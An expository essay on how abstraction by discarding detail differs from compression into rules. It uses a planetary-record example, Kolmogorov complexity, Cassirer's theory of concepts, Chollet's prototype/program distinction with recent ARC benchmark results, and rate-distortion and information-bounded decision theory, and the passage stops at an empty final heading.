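# Two senses of abstraction: discarding detail and finding compact structure

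## Two ways to shorten a record of planetary motion

Abstraction is the step from particular cases to something more general, such as from individual oaks and birches to "tree", or from a list of falling stones to a law of falling. The word covers two operations. Coarse-graining means treating different cases as the same, which loses some of the detail that distinguished them. Structural compression means finding a shorter description that generates the cases, with or without losing detail. Both operations shorten a body of data, which is probably why the same word is used for both. But they shorten it by different means, so it isn't obvious that a learner that improves at one must improve at the other.

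### One table, shortened twice

Suppose an astronomer records a planet's position 1,000 times at equal intervals, each time writing down two coordinates, x and y, in the plane of its orbit. Each coordinate is a whole number between 0 and 1,048,575, which takes 20 binary digits (bits) to write, so the record is 1,000 × 2 × 20 = 40,000 bits long. The first 15 bits of each coordinate describe the planet's position, and the last five are measurement error, as unpredictable as coin tosses.

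To coarse-grain the record, she crosses out the last ten digits of each coordinate, which leaves 20,000 bits. Each coordinate now takes one of 1,024 values instead of roughly a million, and each value stands for 1,024 neighbouring readings. A plot still shows the orbit, but blurred. Half of what she crossed out was error, which is no use for studying the planet, but the rest was real information about where the planet was, and nobody can recover it from a blurred reading alone.

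In structural compression, she replaces the table with a rule of motion, a few starting values (where the planet was at the first observation, how fast it was moving and in what direction, how strongly the Sun pulls) and a list of the leftover errors. Running the rule forward from the starting values gives the first 15 digits of each coordinate on each of the 1,000 dates, and adding the errors restores the original table exactly. The errors take 1,000 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 bits and the rule and starting values take far fewer, so this lossless description is shorter than the blurred table.

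The numbers are idealised, because real errors are not confined to the last five digits and occasionally change the sixth. But the split itself is standard. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a series of observations of heavenly bodies as one string for the laws of gravity and the observational settings, followed by another for the measurement errors. They call the first string meaningful information and the second accidental information.

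### Bits, codes and programs

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word to J. W. Tukey and gave the example of a relay, a switch with two stable positions that stores one bit. Ten relays store ten bits, because they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of positions. Shannon's teletype, which can send any of 32 symbols at any moment, carries five bits per symbol. The error in each of the astronomer's coordinates also takes five bits to record, since five binary digits form 32 patterns.

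A code pairs each possible message with a string of binary digits. The code is lossless if every string stands for exactly one message, and lossy if several messages share a string, in which case the receiver gets an approximation. The blurred table is lossy because 1,024 different readings share the same ten digits.

A program is a string of instructions that a computer follows to print the message. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, illustrate the idea with a friend on Mars who needs a table of logarithms. The sender can transmit the whole table, which is safe but requires a long message, or a few rules for computing logarithms, which requires only a short one. If the friend wants football results instead, no such rules exist, so the sender must transmit every result.

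A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. A run of 10,000 ones has a very short program, but most strings, like the football results, can't be shortened much. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a counting argument. There are fewer short programs than strings, so among strings of any given length, fewer than one in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in a thousand, for example, can be shortened by more than ten bits.

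Entropy is Shannon's measure, and it belongs to the source of the messages and not to any single message. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

No lossless code can have an average length shorter than the entropy, and the best one comes within one bit of it. For 32 equally likely error patterns, the entropy is five bits. It would be lower if small errors were more common than large ones, because a good code would then give the common errors short strings. Entropy and program length can differ greatly for a single record. If a source that emits every string of 1,000 binary digits with equal probability happens to emit 1,000 zeros, the code that is best on average still uses 1,000 bits for that string, while a program can print it with a few instructions.

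Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing saves, on average, in describing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. If all readings were equally likely, a coordinate would have 20 bits of entropy. Ten of them would remain after a look at its blurred version, so the mutual information between the two would be ten bits. Between the last five digits of a reading and the planet's true position it is zero.

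This is the exact sense in which those digits are noise. More generally, a model is the part of a description that captures the regularities in the data, and noise is whatever the model leaves unexplained. In the astronomer's second description, the rule and its starting values are the model, and the list of errors is the noise.

### How far the example can be trusted

In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, McAllister argues that empirical data sets are incompressible, and that laws of nature only pick out patterns that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise. The invented record is a counterexample to the first claim, since it was constructed so that 30,000 of its 40,000 bits follow from the rule and the starting values. The second claim holds up better. The law does not shorten the 10,000 bits of error, and an astronomer who wants to keep every digit has to store them whatever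 physics she knows.

Chibbaro and Vulpiani raise a more awkward problem with the phrase "a few starting values". They consider a simple rule: take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part. In binary, this moves the point one place to the right and removes the digit in front of it. Any error in the starting number doubles at every step, so the receiver can get the thousandth value as accurately as the first only if the sender supplies about 1,000 extra bits of the starting number. By then the starting number more or less repeats the table. The rule is short, but for nearly all starting numbers its output can't be compressed. Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic, and three bodies moving under gravity are usually chaotic. The planetary record is a favourable case because it covers one planet, moving regularly, over a stretch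 of time that isn't too long.

Astronomers had a structural description of planetary motion long before they had the right one. Boccaletti (2001), *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse*, recounts that for some eighteen centuries they built every planetary motion out of circles. Copernicus counted 34 circles for the whole system, five of them for Mars. Kepler's best model using circles matched Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars to within eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's diameter, according to the University of Illinois' *New Astronomy (1609)*. No earlier model had come near that. But Kepler knew that Tycho's observations were accurate to four minutes, as the Linda Hall Library explains, so he rejected the model. He then tried an ellipse, and the discrepancy disappeared. Case Western Reserve University's *Kepler Applies the Scientific Method* quotes him as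 writing that "those eight minutes pointed the road to a complete reformation in astronomy".

If Tycho had kept only ten bits of each angle, he would have divided the circle's 21,600 minutes of arc into steps of about 21 minutes, and a discrepancy of eight minutes would usually have been lost in rounding. A statistician with enough rounded observations might still have detected it, but Kepler would have had little reason to look. Coarse-graining can thus destroy the evidence that structural compression needs. How much detail can safely be dropped depends on how much of it is noise, which is hard to know before one has a good model.

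### Four things that "more compute" can mean

People who ask what better learners will do with their data often speak of "capacity" or "compute", but both terms are imprecise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "compute" can mean a number of calculations, the chips that perform them, or the chips together with the software and infrastructure around them. Four resources matter for the two kinds of abstraction, and each has a different function.

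One is the number of **bits stored or transmitted**. This is capacity in Shannon's sense. A relay holds one bit, and a teletype that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. An astronomer with room for 20,000 bits can keep the blurred table. With room for 30,000, she can keep 15 digits of each coordinate and drop only error. If she knows no rule, extra storage only lets her keep finer detail.

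**Model size** is the number of parameters in a neural network, the numbers adjusted during training. It limits how much the network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network would need about 11,000 parameters to store the full planetary table. When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached capacity and only then began to learn general patterns. This suggests that a larger network might even take longer to find a rule.

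In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied a more rule-bound task. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on modular division, which is division on a clock face with a prime number of hours. For several primes, the smallest networks that mastered the task were, by their estimate, slightly too small to have stored the training answers as a table, so they must have found something more compact. The estimate is approximate, however, and the margin was slim. Somewhat larger networks had room for the table but still learned to answer unseen questions without first memorising the ones they had seen, so capacity alone does not determine whether a network stores a table or a rule. Even larger networks did memorise first. Song and Ye's explanation is that larger networks memorise faster, and past a certain size they memorise the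 answers before they learn the rule.

**Running time** is the work of using a description one already has. The blurred table needs hardly any, because the reader just looks up a row. The rule of motion needs more, because someone has to calculate forward from the starting values. Running time has also become important in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress to extra computing at the time of use rather than to larger models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's measured performance depends on how much of this computing the model gets and how the tester allocates it.

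Running time also affects what counts as noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a secret starting key into a longer output. The output looks like coin tosses to any observer who lacks the key and has only a realistic amount of computing time, but is highly regular to one with unlimited time.

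**Search and training compute** is the work of finding the description. Kepler spent almost ten years on the orbit of Mars, and a student can now use his ellipse in an afternoon. For a large AI model, this work is training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. More search can find a shorter description, but it cannot in general show that none shorter exists. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A search can keep lowering its upper estimate, and may even reach the right answer without anyone being able to tell.

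When a learner gets more of these resources, its concepts might become finer, so that it separates cases it used to lump together, as the astronomer does when she has room for 15 digits instead of ten. They might also become deeper, so that a rule replaces a table, or one rule replaces several. Both changes might happen, or neither might, if the learner uses the new resource to store more noise. Some AI researchers expect more compute to bring finer concepts, but their prediction is vague until they specify the resource, because extra storage and extra search may have different effects.

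## How philosophers and AI researchers have drawn the distinction

Philosophers distinguished the two operations before anyone could measure a description in bits. Ernst Cassirer argued in 1910 that logic textbooks had described only one way of forming a general concept, and that mathematics and physics use another. His argument appeared in English in *Substance and Function and Einstein's Theory of Relativity* (1923). More recently, an AI researcher and several philosophers of science have drawn similar distinctions, but they don't all draw the line in the same place.

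### Cassirer's two theories of the concept

On the traditional theory, which Cassirer traces back to Aristotle, people form a concept by comparing things, keeping the features they share and dropping the rest. Comparing oaks, beeches and birches yields "tree", comparing trees and ferns yields "plant", and so on. Each step covers more things and keeps fewer features, until the most general concept, "something", applies to everything because it has no features left.

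Cassirer thinks this is the opposite of what science does, because a scientific concept should make our ideas more definite. He also notes that the instruction to keep what is common doesn't specify which common features matter. In an example from the philosopher Hermann Lotze, cherries and meat are both red, juicy and edible, but a concept covering just those two wouldn't help us understand either. Aristotle could answer this because he believed that the shared features of a species come from a real form at work in each of its members. Later empiricists such as Berkeley and Mill kept the procedure but compared mental images instead of things. A concept then becomes whatever remains after memory blurs the differences, which is coarse-graining, much like the astronomer's blurred table. On this view, thinking depends on what Cassirer calls a "fortunate gift of forgetfulness".

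His alternative is a concept that gives the law of a series. He writes it F(a, b, c, …), where the small letters are the cases and F is the relation that leads from one to the next. F is neither another case nor a part that all the cases contain. He finds an early form of the idea in the eighteenth-century mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert, who noticed that a mathematician who generalises a formula has to be able to derive all the special cases from it. A philosopher who generalises by leaving out detail can't recover the special cases.

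Cassirer's example is the family of curves of the second order, better known as conic sections. Up to their position on the page and the direction they face, a single equation covers the circle, the ellipse, the parabola and the hyperbola:

y² = 2px + (e² − 1)x²

Here p is a positive number that sets the size of the curve, and e, which is zero or greater, sets its shape. With e = 0 the equation gives a circle of radius p. Values of e between 0 and 1 give ellipses, e = 1 gives a parabola, and larger values give hyperbolas. As e grows, each kind of curve passes smoothly into the next. Kepler's ellipse for Mars has an e of about 0.09, which is one reason circles had worked so well for astronomers.

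The traditional method forms a concept of these curves by dropping every feature they don't all share. It drops closure because circles and ellipses are closed but parabolas and hyperbolas are not, the number of branches because a hyperbola has two and the others have one, and the centre because a parabola has none. This leaves something like "plane curve with an axis of symmetry", which also describes a hanging chain and isn't enough to reconstruct an ellipse. The equation, by contrast, gives every point of a curve once p and e are chosen.

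All four curves do share the feature of obeying a second-degree equation, as a defender of the traditional theory could point out. But nobody can see this feature by looking at the curves, and "keep what is common" gives no reason to prefer it to the axis of symmetry. Cassirer's more general answer is that things are alike only from some point of view, which the person comparing them has to supply. The formal theory of dropping detail similarly depends on its user, who has to supply a score for how bad each loss is.

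Ordinary concepts are often less empty than the traditional theory implies. Lotze observed that when we form the concept "metal" from gold, silver, copper and lead, we keep the thought that a metal has some colour and some density. Cassirer takes this as a step towards his own view, since a variable has replaced a fixed property. But if we can't infer gold's colour from its density, we still have to record each value separately for every metal. The conic equation saves this work, and counts as structural compression, because it relates the values to each other. Once p and e are fixed, each x determines y up to its sign.

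A law can also separate cases that no observer could tell apart by looking. Mill held that arithmetic generalises from experience with groups of objects such as pebbles. Cassirer replies that 753,684 is as distinct from its neighbours as three is from two or four, even though a group of 753,684 pebbles looks no different from a group of 753,683. The distinction comes from the rule for continuing the number series. So finding a rule could let a learner draw finer distinctions without storing more detail about the cases.

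Commentators differ on what the argument establishes. Jeremy Heis, in a dissertation on Cassirer, reads it chiefly as a claim that the theory of concept formation by abstraction doesn't fit modern mathematics, because modern mathematics unifies older structures under a new point of view. He adds that Cassirer uses Kant's account of concepts as rules to defend the new logic of Frege and Russell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Cassirer* emphasises the historical thesis that scientific theories themselves form a series, each containing its predecessor as an approximate special case, as non-Euclidean geometry contains Euclid's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives the broadest reading, treating F(a, b, c, …) as Cassirer's model for how the mind forms experience in every kind of human activity.

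The narrow reading is the best supported, because the conic equation shows that a concept can become more general without losing content. The equation doesn't show that every set of data follows such a law; football results, for example, don't. Cassirer also doesn't explain how a learner would find a law, since his subject is the logic of concepts.

### Chollet's prototypes and programs

François Chollet (2023), in *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, made a similar distinction for machine learning. Prototype-centred abstraction needs a set of typical examples, or prototypes, and a measure of distance. A face detector, for instance, can compare a new image with its prototypes and accept it if it is near enough. The learner gets the prototypes by clustering concrete samples, and it ignores details that the prototypes don't contain.

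Program-centred abstraction needs a structure of operations whose inputs can vary, such as a function that sorts any list. The learner forms this structure by noticing that several special-purpose functions do the same thing to different inputs and merging them into one function.

Chollet illustrates the value of programs with addition. He begins with separate facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 10 = 12, then gives a table for adding 2 to various numbers, in which he includes the mistake 2 + 3 = 7. Finally, he writes a short program that works on binary digits. It adds each column without carrying, works out the carries, shifts them one place to the left, and repeats the process on these two results until there is nothing to carry. For 2 + 3, which is 10 + 11 in binary, the columns give 01 and the shifted carry gives 100. Combining them gives 101, or 5, and nothing is left to carry. The program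 is right even for pairs of numbers that nobody has tried, whereas a wrong entry in the table affects only one sum and gives no information about the others.

Chollet's distinction matches the one between coarse-graining and structural compression closely but not exactly. A program that reports whether a whole number is odd or even coarse-grains, because it sorts infinitely many numbers into two classes. Yet it uses no prototypes or distances, and it groups 7 with 101 even though 7 is nearer to 8. Chollet distinguishes abstractions by how a learner represents them, not by whether they lose detail.

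Chollet used the distinction to argue that transformers are very good at prototype-centred abstraction and that nobody had yet shown how to get from there to programs. His reason was that a transformer represents words as points in a continuous space and generalises by interpolating between them. As evidence he cited ARC, a set of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles he had designed. Each puzzle shows a few grids, typically three, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Every puzzle is new, so resemblance to familiar cases should help little. In 2023 the best language models solved about 5–10% when simply asked, basic program search solved about 30%, and people solved over 80%. Chollet left open whether the 5–10% came from crude reasoning or from memorised patterns, and called for research into the question.

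### What the newer ARC scores show

Those scores are now out of date. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the December 2026 results, the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score for a general-purpose model was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one test setup and 99.9% under another.

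How these systems work bears more directly on Chollet's claim than their scores do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open language model. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model independently write and test programs that might produce the transformation, and a further step revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each copy tries short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The system scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards, without training any weights on the test games. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanism as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this procedure and 95.35% with it, counting reruns of its weaker games at a higher reasoning setting.

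ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra expressed the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This looks much more like program-centred abstraction than comparison with stored examples.

Constantin (2026) is more sceptical in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and controls what it can carry from one step to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model keep notes. The other harness also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, and that change alone raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already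 reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from the same two features. But the model still had to work out the rules of each unfamiliar game itself, and the extra memory kept it from losing what it had worked out.

The results also show that reasoning effort mattered much less when Astra's earlier reasoning was preserved. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With earlier reasoning preserved, the score stayed between 98% and 100% across the same range. Under the standard harness, the maximum setting cost about $26,000, compared with about $48,000 for the medium setting, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more.

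Chollet's 2023 claim has turned out to be wrong about what systems built on transformers can do. A narrower version could still be true, in which the network itself only interpolates and the programs exist in the text it writes and the computer that runs them. Benchmark scores can't show whether this version is true, but Song and Ye's small networks are evidence against a strict form of it, because they apparently had no room for a table of answers.

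His proposed remedy has fared better. He wanted neural networks to guide a search through possible programs, and the new systems do roughly that. Search without neural guidance remains much weaker on these puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program-searching system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the leading neural entry from 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

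### Subtractive and generative abstraction

Philosophers of science usually discuss abstraction in connection with models, such as a set of equations that represents a pendulum. Stuart and Kozlov, in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, call the standard notion subtractive abstraction. A scientist picks something to study, the target, and leaves some of its details out of the model. The target stays the same throughout. Subtraction is reversible in the sense that the scientist still has the pendulum and can put the details back later. Coarse-graining is irreversible because someone with only the blurred table can't recover the missing digits.

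They contrast this with generative abstraction, an idea they take from abstract painting. A painter might begin with a tree and end with an arrangement of lines that no longer depicts it and instead represents something else, such as a feeling. They argue that a scientific model can also stop representing its original target and direct attention to a new one.

The main case comes from Nancy Nersessian's long study of a neuroengineering laboratory whose researchers wanted to understand how brains learn. They took neurons from rat embryos, broke the connections between them and placed them on a dish with 60 electrodes, where the cells grew new connections. Bursts of activity kept sweeping across the whole dish, and at first the researchers regarded them as noise. One of them then built a computer model of the dish, in which he could measure every connection and replay every run. Displaying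 the model's activity as a network revealed about ten types of burst, and the group, which had started with brains, began to study the simulated dish's bursts for their own sake.

On the whole, this was not structural compression, because the computer model was not a shorter way of writing down the dish recordings. Its builder added material that the recordings didn't contain, including a figure from the literature of about 50,000 connections for 1,000 neurons, and adjusted the program until its behaviour resembled the dish's. Nobody expected to recover the recordings from it. The researchers came closer to structural compression when they condensed a mass of activity by sorting it into ten types. They described the burst patterns as information that had always been in their data. But finding that pattern was one step in a process whose overall aim had shifted.

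Cases with no original are even clearer. Stuart and Kozlov include under generative abstraction the minimal cell, which biologists build to see how small a genome can be while the cell still works. It has no earlier record to reproduce. Adding details from a human liver cell would make it less minimal without restoring anything missing. Kepler's ellipse is the reverse case. It compresses the observations of Mars very well, and its target is the orbit of Mars throughout. So each kind of abstraction can occur without the other.

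### Marie Tharp's map of the ocean floor

Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, doubts that even ordinary scientific abstraction consists only of omitting detail. She examines how the oceanographer Marie Tharp mapped the Atlantic floor in the 1950s. Ships had measured the depth along scattered tracks. Tharp and her colleagues plotted these soundings as profiles, with heights exaggerated forty times relative to distances, and sketched the mountains and valleys along each track. They filled the large gaps between tracks by continuing the trends they saw. The map showed a mountain chain with a rift valley along its crest, which helped win acceptance for continental drift.

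Tharp left things out of her map, most obviously the water, but Sánchez-Dorado gives three reasons why omission alone doesn't describe her abstraction. First, omission and distortion went together, since a sea floor without water needed imaginary sunlight and shadows to be legible. Second, Tharp didn't know in advance which features were relevant, and found out partly by making the map. Third, her abstractions connected scattered measurements into a pattern that nobody had seen. Sánchez-Dorado concludes that abstraction combines omission with creative ordering.

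The objection about relevance is the strongest, and Kepler's eight minutes of arc support it. The ordering has something in common with structural compression. Tharp used a pattern to fill in places where she had no soundings, as the conic equation fills in points that nobody has measured. But she made educated guesses, and no explicit rule would recover the original depths.

Sánchez-Dorado also draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who wrote that "recognizing patterns is very much a matter of inventing and imposing them". Requiring a complete description limits that freedom somewhat. If the astronomer imposes a pattern that the planet doesn't follow, her list of errors gets longer, and her description may end up longer than the original table.

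### A rule, a program or a new object

The four accounts agree fairly well about what it means to leave detail out. They differ over what else abstraction can be.

| Account | Abstraction by leaving out | The alternative | What the alternative requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassirer | Keeping only shared features | The law of a series | A rule from which each case follows |
| Chollet | Prototypes and a distance | Shared operations | A program that runs on new inputs |
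| Stuart and Kozlov | Subtractive abstraction | Generative abstraction | A new object, which need not depict the original target |
| Sánchez-Dorado | Omission | Omission with creative ordering | New connections that make the data intelligible |

Cassirer's rules and Chollet's programs come closest to structural compression, but neither has to be short. For example, Chollet's faulty table for adding 2 is a program, but it saves no space because it only lists its answers. Treating laws as short programs adds the missing condition that the rule and whatever it leaves unexplained should together take fewer bits to write down than the cases.

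A law in Cassirer's sense only has to determine the cases, whereas a program has to produce them in a reasonable time, and a learner has to find it first. The pseudorandom generator follows a law that is quick to run, but nobody without the key could realistically find it.

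## Dropping detail under a limited budget of bits

The astronomer had no particular reason to think that crossing out the last ten digits of every coordinate was the best use of 20,000 bits. She might have lost less by keeping more digits of x than of y, or by encoding several positions together. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy codes, is the formal theory of coarse-graining. It gives the smallest possible loss for a given number of bits.

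### The fewest bits for a given accuracy

The theory starts from a source that produces values of X with known probabilities. A code turns each value into a summary, written X̂, and a distortion measure d(x, x̂) measures how bad the summary x̂ is when the true value is x. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, set this measure out as a table with an entry for each pair of a letter the source can produce and a letter the receiver might end up with. The average distortion weights each entry by how often that pair occurs.

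Whoever uses the theory has to fill in the table. For planetary positions, the entries might be squared errors, so that an error of two units counts four times as much as an error of one. For a typed message, every wrong letter might count as 1.

The rate is the mutual information between the value and its summary. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

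R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of summarising X whose average distortion is at most D.

A "way of summarising" is a set of probabilities p(x̂|x), so the same value may be summarised differently on different occasions. *Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) states the theorem that R(D) is the smallest number of bits per value with which a code can describe a long run of independent values to within an average distortion of D.

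Suppose we want to record a series of fair coin flips. A perfect record takes one bit per flip. With only half a bit per flip, we could record every second flip and guess the others, which would get 25% of the flips wrong. The best codes get only about 11% wrong. They take a long run of flips and record which sequence in a fixed list matches it most closely, which spreads the errors across the whole run.

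R(D) never rises when the limit D is relaxed, because any summary that meets the strict limit also meets the looser one. It is also convex, so each extra bit reduces the distortion by no more than the bit before it. The rate reaches zero once the limit is loose enough for a blind guess to meet it, which for the coin happens at 50% errors.

### One, two and three bits for a Gaussian quantity

Kostina and Tuncel (2017), in *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources*, note that this minimisation rarely has an explicit solution. One exception is a quantity with a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), scored by squared error. If its variance is σ², then

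R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), or equivalently D = σ² × 2^(−2R).

The formula comes from comparing the uncertainty before and after the summary. A Gaussian with variance v has an uncertainty of ½ log₂ v plus a constant. The variance is σ² before the summary, and the average squared error is D after it. A Gaussian has the greatest uncertainty of any distribution with a given squared error, so the summary must remove at least ½ log₂ σ² − ½ log₂ D bits. Equitz and Cover give the summary that removes exactly this much. It is Gaussian with variance σ² − D, and the true values scatter around it with variance D.

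For example, a planet's deviation from its predicted position might have a standard deviation of 8 arcminutes, and so a variance of 64 square arcminutes.

| Bits per value | Average squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 8 minutes |
| 1 | 16 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 minute |

Each bit halves the typical error. But the first bit takes 48 off the squared error, the second 12 and the third only 3.

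These figures apply to long runs of values encoded together. Encoding one value at a time gives a larger error. Equitz and Cover work out that the best use of a single bit is then to record whether the value is above or below average, and the receiver guesses a point about 0.8 standard deviations from the average on that side. The average squared error is 0.363σ², or about 23 here instead of 16.

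### Decisions when information has a price

Often a summary matters only because of what someone does with it. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, therefore replace the summary with an action and the distortion with a utility. An agent makes an observation y, chooses an action x and receives U(x,y). It chooses its behaviour, the probabilities p(x|y), to maximise

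average U(x,y) − (1/β) × I(x;y).

The mutual information measures how much the agent's action depends on what it observed, and 1/β sets how heavily that dependence is penalised. Genewein and Braun derive this penalty by imagining an agent with a default habit, a set of probabilities for its actions before it has observed anything. The penalty for departing from the habit grows with the distance between the habit and the agent's actual behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two coincide. The habit with the smallest average penalty is the agent's own average behaviour, p(x), and with that habit the average penalty equals the mutual information.

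When β is very large, there is almost no penalty for using information, and the agent takes the best action for each observation. When β is close to zero, the agent does the same thing whatever it observes, which Genewein and Braun call maximal abstraction. They argue that an agent groups situations together because it can't process enough information to tell them apart, whereas the usual view treats grouping as extra work.

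Two equations describe the best behaviour:

p(x|y) = p(x) × e^(βU(x,y)) / Z(y)

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y), summed over all observations y.

The first equation gives the best response to each observation for a given habit. It starts from the habit and shifts probability towards actions with high utility, and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to one. The second gives the habit that results from those responses. Each equation depends on the other's result, so the solver guesses a habit that gives every action some chance, then applies the two in turn until the probabilities stop changing. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and Genewein and Braun note that it is guaranteed to converge to the maximum.

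### Two tasks and a compromise

Their first example has two equally likely tasks, and the agent always observes which task it faces. Each action is a pair of numbers. The reward is the first number in task 1 and the difference between the two numbers in task 2.

| Action | Utility in task 1 | Utility in task 2 | Use at β = 100 | Use at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | Never | Never |
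| [0, 1] | 0 | 1 | Always in task 2 | Never |
| [0.7, 0] | 0.7 | 0.7 | Never | Always in both tasks |
| [1, 1] | 1 | 0 | Always in task 1 | Never |

At β = 100 the agent earns 1 every time, and its actions carry one bit of information about the task. At β = 1 it takes the compromise action in both tasks and earns 0.7, using no information about the task.

The two tasks mirror each other, so if the solver starts with equal shares, each round multiplies an action's share of the habit by the average of e^(βU) over the two tasks, apart from a factor common to all actions. That average is e^(0.7β) for the compromise and (e^β + 1)/2 for each specialised action. At β = 1 these are 2.01 and 1.86, so the compromise's share grows by about 8% relative to each specialised action's in every round. It rises from 25% to 30% after one round and eventually to 100%. At β = 100 the average is vastly larger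 for the specialised actions, so they displace the compromise.

The two averages are equal at β ≈ 1.8 (1/β ≈ 0.55), where Genewein and Braun's simulation switches abruptly from one regime to the other. The entropy of the agent's overall behaviour peaks there at 1.585 bits (log₂ 3), because three actions are equally likely, then drops quickly to zero as 1/β rises further.

Just below the penalty per bit at which the agent switches to the compromise action, it is already unreliable. It picks the right specialised action about 86% of the time, so it earns 0.86 on average. Its actions carry about 0.41 bits, and the penalty for these is 0.16, which leaves 0.70. The compromise action also earns 0.70 but uses no bits, so it becomes the better choice when the penalty per bit is slightly higher.

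The change is abrupt only for an agent that incurs a penalty for each bit it uses. An agent with a fixed budget of bits would change gradually. With 0.2 bits, for instance, its best policy is to take the compromise about half the time and a specialised action otherwise, for an average of about 0.78. So when a learner suddenly starts to make a new distinction, the cause may be a small change in the penalty per bit rather than a jump in how much information it can hold.

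### More bits allow finer distinctions but don't require them

A learner given a larger bit budget never has to lump more cases together. It can keep its old summary and leave the extra bits unused, so the lowest distortion it can reach either falls or stays the same. This partly supports the idea that more capacity brings finer concepts. But it guarantees only what the learner can achieve, and the best use of a larger budget may not add the kind of distinctions an observer expects.

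Genewein and Braun's second example shows refinement coming to a stop. The agent colours the cells of a 3×3 grid black or white, so it has 2⁹ = 512 possible actions, and it faces three tasks:

- Task 1 pays one unit per black cell, provided that one row and one column are entirely white. Otherwise it pays nothing.
- Task 2 pays four units for any pattern with exactly four black cells, and nothing for any other pattern.
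- Task 3 pays one unit per black cell if the number of black cells is even, and nothing if it is odd.

The maximum reward in task 1 is four units. Nine patterns reach this maximum, each with one row and one column white and the other four cells black. In task 2, the reward is also four units for these nine patterns, and for 117 others. The best patterns for task 3 have eight black cells.

At β = 10 the agent earns the maximum in every task, yet it treats tasks 1 and 2 as the same. In both, it draws from the same nine patterns and never uses the other 117. If the tasks are equally likely, its actions carry about 0.92 bits of information about which task it faces. Telling all three apart would take 1.58 bits and earn it nothing more. At β = 0.1 the agent uses the same nine patterns in task 3 too, where they earn four units instead of eight, so it treats all three tasks the same.

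This result holds only if using information carries some penalty, however small. Without one, an agent that used different four-cell patterns in tasks 1 and 2 would do equally well. So the theory explains why a learner with spare capacity doesn't need a useless distinction, but it doesn't rule out the learner making one anyway.

The budget in these examples also covers only bits. Genewein and Braun acknowledge that their framework leaves out the computation needed to find the habit p(x). A straightforward solver has to evaluate every action in every task, which means 1,536 utilities for the 3×3 grid. A 10×10 grid has more than 10³⁰ patterns, far too many for this method. An agent might have plenty of bits and still fail to find the best way to use them. The shortage of bits can also come from outside the agent because, as Genewein and Braun point out, a small sample or a noisy observation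 limits the information available, however much computing power the agent has.

### Where the extra bits go

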